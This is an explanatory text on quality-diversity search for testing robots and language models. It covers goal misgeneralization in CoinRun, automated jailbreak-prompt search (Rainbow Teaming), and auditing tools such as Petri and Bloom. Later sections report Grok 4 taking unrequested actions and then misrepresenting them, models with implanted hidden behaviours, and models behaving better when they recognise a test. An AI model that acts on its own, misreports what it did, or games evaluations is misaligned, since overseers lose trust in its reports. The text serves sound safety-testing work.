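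Replaying elites on a real robot can show which simulated failures don't happen in reality, but it can't reveal failures that the simulator misses, because those never become elites. A hardware test should therefore include some scenarios from cells that look safe in simulation, as Fremont and colleagues did. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021) describes an easier check, which is to look for the same scenario in recordings of real driving and run the system on the recorded sensor data. This only works for situations that somebody has already recorded, so it is least useful for rare ones.

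Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, said that a simulator can be good enough for testing planning but unsuitable for testing perception. By that standard, the failures of the joystick arm and the labelling robot are among the more believable in the table, because they follow from rules for guessing a person's goal, which a simulator can run unchanged. The main doubt about these failures is whether people behave like the simulated user. The lane-keeping network and the instructed robots depend on camera images, so the simulator's images are also a source of error.

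### Why a filled cell gives no probability

Suppose a failure is valid and happens on the real robot too. A designer still needs to know how often to expect it. The probability of failure in use is the sum, over all cells, of

(share of real use that falls in the cell) × (share of those situations in which the system fails).

An archive doesn't record how often the situations in a cell occur in real use or how often the robot fails in them. Suppose one cell covers 20 per cent of real use and the robot fails in 0.1 per cent of those situations, while another covers 0.1 per cent of use and the robot fails in 90 per cent of those. The first cell adds 0.02 percentage points to the overall failure rate and the second adds 0.09, but they look the same in the archive because each stores one time-out.

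*Adaptive stress testing*, which researchers first developed for systems that prevent aircraft collisions, looks for the most likely failure. The tester supplies a probability p for each disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a shaky hand movement. The search then chooses disturbances x₁, x₂, … that lead to a failure and make

log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + …

as large as possible. If a user's hand strays from the path by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, five deviations of 1 centimetre are about seven times as likely as a single one of 3 centimetres with the rest at zero. If both lead to a failure, the search prefers the five small ones.

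The joystick archive happens to do something close to this. It measures variation as the square root of the sum of the squared deviations, which under the same assumption ranks individual paths by how likely they are. The column failure occurred at the likely end of that ranking, so it is more worrying than a failure that requires a very shaky hand.

The most likely failure is still not the probability of failing, because thousands of less likely failures can add up to more. *Importance sampling* estimates the total. It draws scenarios from a distribution q in which failures are common, then corrects for having done so. If p(θ) is the probability of scenario θ in real use, the estimate from N simulations is

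(1/N) · Σ p(θᵢ)/q(θᵢ), summed over the scenarios that fail.

Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000. Nine times out of ten, a set of 10,000 ordinary random simulations would contain no failures. If q makes every failing scenario a thousand times as common, about 100 of the 10,000 simulations fail. Each failure has a weight of 1/1,000, so the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.001 / 10,000, or 1 in 100,000.

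If q leaves out some kind of failure, the estimate will be too low, and a tester could not detect the error from the results. A varied archive could help, because the tester could build q by sampling around elites from many different cells. But every estimate of this kind also needs p, which has to come from real use. Traffic recordings make that feasible for cars. For an assistive arm, someone would first have to collect data on the bottles on users' tables.

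### One failure in four rollouts

When the outcome is partly random, a scenario can enter the archive by chance alone, and Q-DEG and the football search repeated each scenario only four times.

A policy that succeeds 90 per cent of the time fails at least once in four rollouts with probability

1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34.

If a policy were equally good in every scene, 34 per cent of scenes would still show a failure. About 275 of the 800 scenes in one of Q-DEG's searches would then count as having mixed results. Even π0.5, which succeeds 98.4 per cent of the time on the usual tasks, would produce about 50 if the search tested the usual scenes 800 times. A count of failing scenes therefore means little unless it is compared with the number expected by chance.

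The error is larger when a search keeps the worst scenario in each cell, as the football search does. With the same 90 per cent policy, about one scene in nineteen shows two or three failures out of four. If twenty scenes land in a cell, there is a 66 per cent chance that at least one shows this many failures. The cell then shows a failure rate of 50 per cent or more for a policy that fails 10 per cent of the time.

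Fresh rollouts can show whether scenes are hard or were selected because of chance failures. When Zhao and colleagues tested the original π0.5 on a held-out part of Q-DEG's scenes, it succeeded in only 38 per cent of attempts. If chance failures alone explained the selection, the rate would have been close to the usual 98 per cent, so the scenes are hard as a group. Each scene again had only four attempts, which is too few to tell whether that particular scene is hard.

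Twenty fresh rollouts would usually distinguish a scene with a 50 per cent failure rate from one with a 10 per cent rate. A tester who kept only scenes with six or more failures would wrongly keep about 1 per cent of the easier scenes and lose about 2 per cent of the harder ones. Doing this for 275 scenes would take 5,500 rollouts, more than the 3,200 used in the search itself. Nikolaidis points out that rough estimates are good enough early in a search, because better scenarios will replace most of the first elites. It would make sense to repeat rollouts only for the elites that survive to the end, starting with those a developer intends to act on.

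## What the cases suggest for testing learned goals

Some of the instructed robots may have learned to reach for a place instead of an object. This would be *goal misgeneralization*, in which a trained system stays capable in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately produced such failures in simple video games. A search for varied failures can find these cases only if it can create situations in which the intended and learned goals call for different actions.

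### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example uses CoinRun, a game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills the character, and only the coin earns a reward. A level ends when the character dies, gets the coin, or has played for 1,000 time steps.

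Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on game levels with many different layouts but always put the coin at the right-hand end, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent still dodged obstacles well but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. In training, running to the end had always earned the same reward as going for the coin, so the reward did not favor learning one goal over the other.

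The problem is easy to fix once someone knows that the coin's position matters. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the agent go for it much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeats the experiment, reports that placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level in training was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

### What a search would find in CoinRun

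Suppose a tester who doesn't know this runs a quality-diversity search on the agent. The objective is 1 if the agent misses the coin and 0 if the agent gets it. The archive has ten intervals for the number of obstacles and ten for the length of the level, and the lowest interval for obstacles contains only levels with none. The agent is good but not perfect, so for every cell with obstacles, the search finds a layout that kills the agent.

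If the search can change only the level's obstacles and length, it fills all 100 cells. The agent dies in 90 of them and gets the coin in the 10 without obstacles. The tester would reasonably conclude that the agent needs more practice with obstacles. But an agent that aims for the end of the level could produce the same archive as one that aims for the coin.

If the search can also move the coin, it keeps different levels in the row without obstacles. The agent can't die there, so the search keeps levels in which the agent runs past the coin, for instance because the coin lies on a ledge above its route. These levels show that the agent learned the wrong goal. The table starts with this search, and each later row of the table changes one thing about it.

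| What the search varies | Measures | Objective | What the archive shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles, length, coin | Number of obstacles; length | Coin missed | Agent runs past the coin in all ten cells without obstacles |
| Obstacles, length | Number of obstacles; length | Coin missed | Agent gets the coin in those ten cells |
| Obstacles, length, coin | Fixed obstacles; moving obstacles | Coin missed | Only one cell has no obstacles, and the other 99 may all show deaths |
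| Obstacles, length, coin | Number of obstacles; length | Agent dies | No failure in the ten cells without obstacles |

The parameters, the measures and the objective each limit what a search can find. The parameters set the hardest limit, because the search can't produce a level that the generator can't build. With unsuitable measures, the search may still come across a level where the agent misses the coin, but it won't store that level if one where the agent dies already fills the same cell, because the two have the same score. With the wrong objective, a missed coin counts as a success, and testers may overlook it because they seldom replay successes.

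A search may have to change objects' colours and shapes, not just their positions, to reveal which goal an agent has learned. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89 per cent of the time, so it had learned to follow the colour more than the shape.

### Telling a wrong goal from a lack of skill

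A low score alone doesn't show whether an agent lacks a skill or has a different aim. In CoinRun, an agent that dies, one that gets stuck and one that runs to the end without the coin all receive a reward of 0. Average scores don't show the difference either. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin always at the end still got it in 59.13 per cent of the test levels. This is weak evidence of partial success, because a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent, and the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

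Langosco and colleagues therefore counted agents that died or got stuck separately from agents that reached the end without the coin. An archive could do the same by using the outcome as a measure, with separate cells for "died", "got stuck" and "reached the end without the coin". A scenario in which the agent died could then no longer keep a scenario in which it missed the coin out of the archive.

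As in the football search, regret is a better objective than failure alone because it doesn't reward impossible levels, such as one where a wall surrounds the coin. But the tester still needs a record of what the agent did.

Testers can replay the elites to look for a possible cause, then change the scenario to test it. The CoinRun agent might have learned to run right, or to run to the wall at the end of the level, where the coin had always been. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases, so it had learned to run right. The part of the system that predicts future reward made its highest predictions just before the wall, so a tester who relied on them would have chosen the wrong explanation.

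The researchers also tried to distinguish the two kinds of failure mathematically, by comparing how well a path fits an agent with a goal and how well it fits a policy without one. In a small grid world, the method assigned a 99.99 per cent probability of pursuing a goal to a policy that walked to the target's old position, and 6.7 per cent to a policy that got stuck when its starting point changed. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so changing the scenario is usually the more useful test.

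### Training against the highest regret

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, used regret to prevent wrong goals during training. Ordinary training maximises the average score over a fixed mix of levels. *Minimax regret* training looks for the policy π with the smallest value of

max over Λ of [best possible score on Λ − score of π on Λ],

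where Λ can be any mix of levels. In practice, an adversary keeps choosing levels on which the current policy has high regret, and the policy trains on those.

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and a mouse has to find cheese that lies in the top left corner in 99 per cent of the training mazes. If the mouse always runs to that corner, its average score is at most 0.01 below the best possible. Training that stops within 0.02 of the best possible average may therefore produce this mouse. An adversary would pick mazes only from the remaining 1 per cent, where the same mouse can score close to 0.

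Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved this in general. Ordinary training can leave the wrong goal in place whenever the share of revealing levels is no larger than the training's margin of error. But if a policy can see the whole level and is within 0.02 of the minimax optimum, it is within 0.02 of the best possible score on every mix of levels.

The researchers then trained agents on three maze games, varying the share of revealing levels from 0.001 to 10 per cent. With ordinary training, agents pursued the wrong goal until that share reached about 10 per cent in two games and about 1 per cent in the third. These agents still scored well on the wrong goal, such as reaching the corner, so they had not simply lost their skill.

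Regret-based training usually needed far fewer revealing levels. The most successful method, ACCEL, stores levels with high regret and makes altered copies of them. When it was given the best possible score for each level, it was robust in all three games at every share of revealing levels above zero.

In most real tasks, nobody knows the best possible score, so a common estimate of regret uses the agent's highest score on that level instead. Suppose an agent averages 1.5 on a level, its record is 1.6 and the best possible score is 2.9. The estimated regret is 0.1 and the true regret is 1.4, so the adversary will probably drop a level it should keep. In one of the three games, where the mouse collects keys to open chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training.

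ACCEL had the same limit as the coin search. If the cheese was in the corner of every original maze and the alterations couldn't move it, the adversary had no revealing levels to choose. When the alterations could put the cheese anywhere, ACCEL prevented the wrong goal even when none of the original mazes were revealing.

The researchers also tried an adversary that looked for low scores instead of high regret. This adversary was rewarded for choosing mazes in which the mouse couldn't reach the cheese, and the agents trained with it didn't become capable in any levels. This is good evidence for using regret, at least where some scenarios are impossible.

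For one maze, Abdel Sadek and colleagues moved the cheese to 122 positions in turn and mapped how well each agent did. The better methods produced agents that coped with more positions, but these agents still did badly at some. The map resembles an archive, but the researchers could fill it by trying every position because they kept the walls and the mouse's starting point fixed. If they had varied more parameters, they would have needed a search. Their results assume that the reward is correct in unusual levels, which is easy to arrange for cheese in a maze but much harder for most real tasks.

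### Searching for prompts

The search in Samvelyan's thesis for prompts that draw unsafe answers comes from *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024). It uses MAP-Elites, with an archive that sorts prompts by ten risk categories, such as fraud or violence, and ten attack styles, such as role play or deliberate misspelling.

In each round, the program picks a stored prompt and a different cell, favouring cells whose current prompts work badly. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell, and the tested model answers it. A judge model then compares this answer with the answer to the cell's current prompt, and the program keeps the prompt that produced the more unsafe answer. The researchers preferred comparisons to scores partly because a score has a maximum, which would bring back the problem of flat objectives.

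After 2,000 rounds, about 92 per cent of the archive's prompts drew unsafe answers from Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, and 98 per cent from Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. The search did worse when it wrote every prompt from scratch or changed prompts only within their own cells. This supports the idea that a solution for one cell can help the search find a solution for another. Samvelyan says the method has also helped evaluate and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models.

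Rainbow Teaming stores each prompt in the cell it asked the language model to write for, without checking that the result belongs there. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, instead used judge models to classify the results. Their archive has 14 risk categories and 11 styles, which makes 154 cells. They trained four small language models to write the prompts, each specialising in some of the styles. For a requested category and style, the reward is the average of

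P(unsafe answer) × P(right category) × P(right style).

If the judges put these probabilities at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the reward is 0.36. A prompt that works but has the wrong style therefore gets a low reward. The next table shows coverage, with the QD-score in brackets. GFlowNets is an earlier method that trains a single model to write varied prompts.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
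|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 40% (32.1) | 66% (53.2) | 46% (60.0) |
| GFlowNets | 74% (80.2) | 75% (77.0) | 80% (101.3) |
| Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming | 96% (102.2) | 98% (93.9) | 98% (130.2) |

Rainbow Teaming started from a weaker set of prompts than the other two methods, so the comparison with it is uneven. The lead over GFlowNets is better evidence that rewarding the requested category and style helps fill the archive.

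Both searches test whether a model's safeguards hold, not what its goals are. A model that answers a disguised harmful request may not have recognised the harm. To find a wrong goal, a tester needs scenarios in which the model can choose, for example, between finishing its task honestly and deceiving its user.

### Audits in simulated scenes

Automated auditing tools create such scenes. In October 2025, the AI company Anthropic released one called Petri and tried it on 14 models. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences, called a seed instruction. An auditor model then simulates the user and the results of any tools the tested model uses, and judge models score the conversation for behaviour such as deception.

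Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) raised the number of seed instructions from 111 to 181. Two auditors ran each one once, for 362 conversations per tested model, and three judges scored every conversation. Reading the conversations revealed that Grok 4 had a pattern of taking actions nobody had asked for and then misrepresenting them when questioned. Anthropic now uses Petri to assess each new Claude model and has also used it to explore simulated workplaces where an agent's failure would do harm.

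*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool that measures how often a model shows one chosen behaviour, such as self-preservation. One model works out what the behaviour would look like, and others write scenarios, run them and score the results from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of rollouts that score at least 7. A typical set has 100 rollouts, and a diversity setting controls how varied they are. At 0.2, a set of 50 consists of ten different scenarios plus four variations of each.

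To test Bloom, Gupta and colleagues secretly instructed models to show ten odd habits. Bloom distinguished these models from ordinary ones for nine of the habits, but not for self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed just as often. The researchers suggest using Petri to discover a behaviour and Bloom to measure how common it is. Robot testers could divide the work in the same way, using an archive to discover behaviours and then measuring how common each one is.

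Petri and Bloom vary their scenarios but don't use an archive, so nothing ensures that they cover every combination of conditions. *AuditBench* (2026) provides some evidence that variety helps. It consists of 56 language models in which researchers implanted hidden behaviours, so that they could check an auditor's answers. The most effective tools had other models write diverse prompts for the tested model. However, some tools that worked well alone did not help the auditing agent, and success depended heavily on how the researchers implanted the behaviour. The benchmark doesn't show whether an archive would work better than simpler ways of varying prompts.

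### Scenarios without natural coordinates

CMA-ES needs lists of numbers, so it can't work directly on a written scene. A search can gradually increase a measurable quantity such as the distance between two bottles, but a conversation has no such coordinates.

MAP-Elites can search over text if a language model makes the changes and the cells are categories described in words, as in Q-DIG and Rainbow Teaming. A newer paper, *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026), searches for the categories themselves, which are kinds of user request that make a model violate its developer's description of how it should behave. The categories are written in ordinary language and are meant to be general enough to occur in real use but specific enough to trigger the violation reliably.

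Such methods make the search possible, but a list of categories can still omit the one that matters, just as the first CoinRun search omitted the coin's position. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a different list of styles would change their scores. The scenarios also depend on which model writes them. When Gupta and colleagues had several models write political questions, GPT-5 produced mostly neutral ones, while Grok 4's leaned towards the Democrats more than any other model's. Using several models would reduce the risk that the scenarios all miss the same situation.

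### Judges that make mistakes

A simulator can measure whether a gripper reached a bottle, but a judge model has to interpret an answer. On 100 answers in the Rainbow Teaming study, two people agreed 83 per cent of the time on whether an answer was unsafe. GPT-4 agreed with people 81 per cent of the time, and the safety classifier Llama Guard agreed with them 78 per cent of the time.

Near-human agreement is reassuring when averaging over many answers, but a search picks out the judge's mistakes, just as it picks out chance failures. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless answers and the search tries 20 prompts in each cell. Even if the tested model never gives an unsafe answer, about a third of the cells (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33 per cent) will contain at least one false alarm.

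A second judge that took no part in the search can remove many of these false alarms. If its mistakes were independent of the first judge's, it would confirm only one false alarm in fifty, but two language models probably share some mistakes. Wang and colleagues had another model reclassify the styles of their finished prompts, and the QD-scores fell by only 2 to 10 per cent. They did not rescore the answers for safety, so this checks only part of the judging.

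Gupta and colleagues compared judge models with people on 40 conversations. The best judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores. The judge and the people agreed most consistently on clear cases, which suggests that people should concentrate on the borderline ones. A person could also read every elite in an archive of 154 cells before anyone acts on it.

### Models that recognise a test

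Unlike a robot arm, many capable language models can tell when they are being tested, and may then behave better than they would in real use. A search helps a little, because if a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, unconvincing scenes score low and more convincing ones replace them in their cells. But if a cell contains no bad behaviour, the model may be safe or may have recognised every scene as a test.

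For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote the seed instructions and added a classifier that makes the auditor revise implausible messages. Together, these changes produced a median drop of 47.3 per cent in how often Claude models said they were in a test. The drop was 21.7 per cent with the new instructions alone and 37.2 per cent with the classifier alone. Anthropic could count only the cases in which a model mentioned the test, so it is unclear how much less often models noticed the test without mentioning it.

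Some clues are easy to remove, such as a simulated user who behaves oddly or a tool that gives inconsistent results. Others are necessary for the test. A model that suddenly has access to secret files may become suspicious, but without the files it has nothing to misuse. Making the temptations less obvious also caused some models to overlook them, so their lower rate of unrequested actions doesn't show that they had become safer.

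Later tools replace more of the simulation with real software. Anthropic has handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, and Petri's third version has an add-on called Dish. Dish runs the tested model inside a real coding program, with that program's own instructions and tools, but the auditor still invents most of the tools' results, according to Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri*. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a similar test that the institute built on Petri, in which the model works as a coding agent inside an AI company.

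Researchers at Anthropic measure realism by showing a judge model one conversation from a test and one from real use, and counting how often it mistakes the test for the real one. Giving the auditor real instructions, tools and code made its tests more convincing by this measure. A quality-diversity search could use realism as one axis of its archive, so that testers could see whether bad behaviour becomes more or less common as the tests become more realistic.
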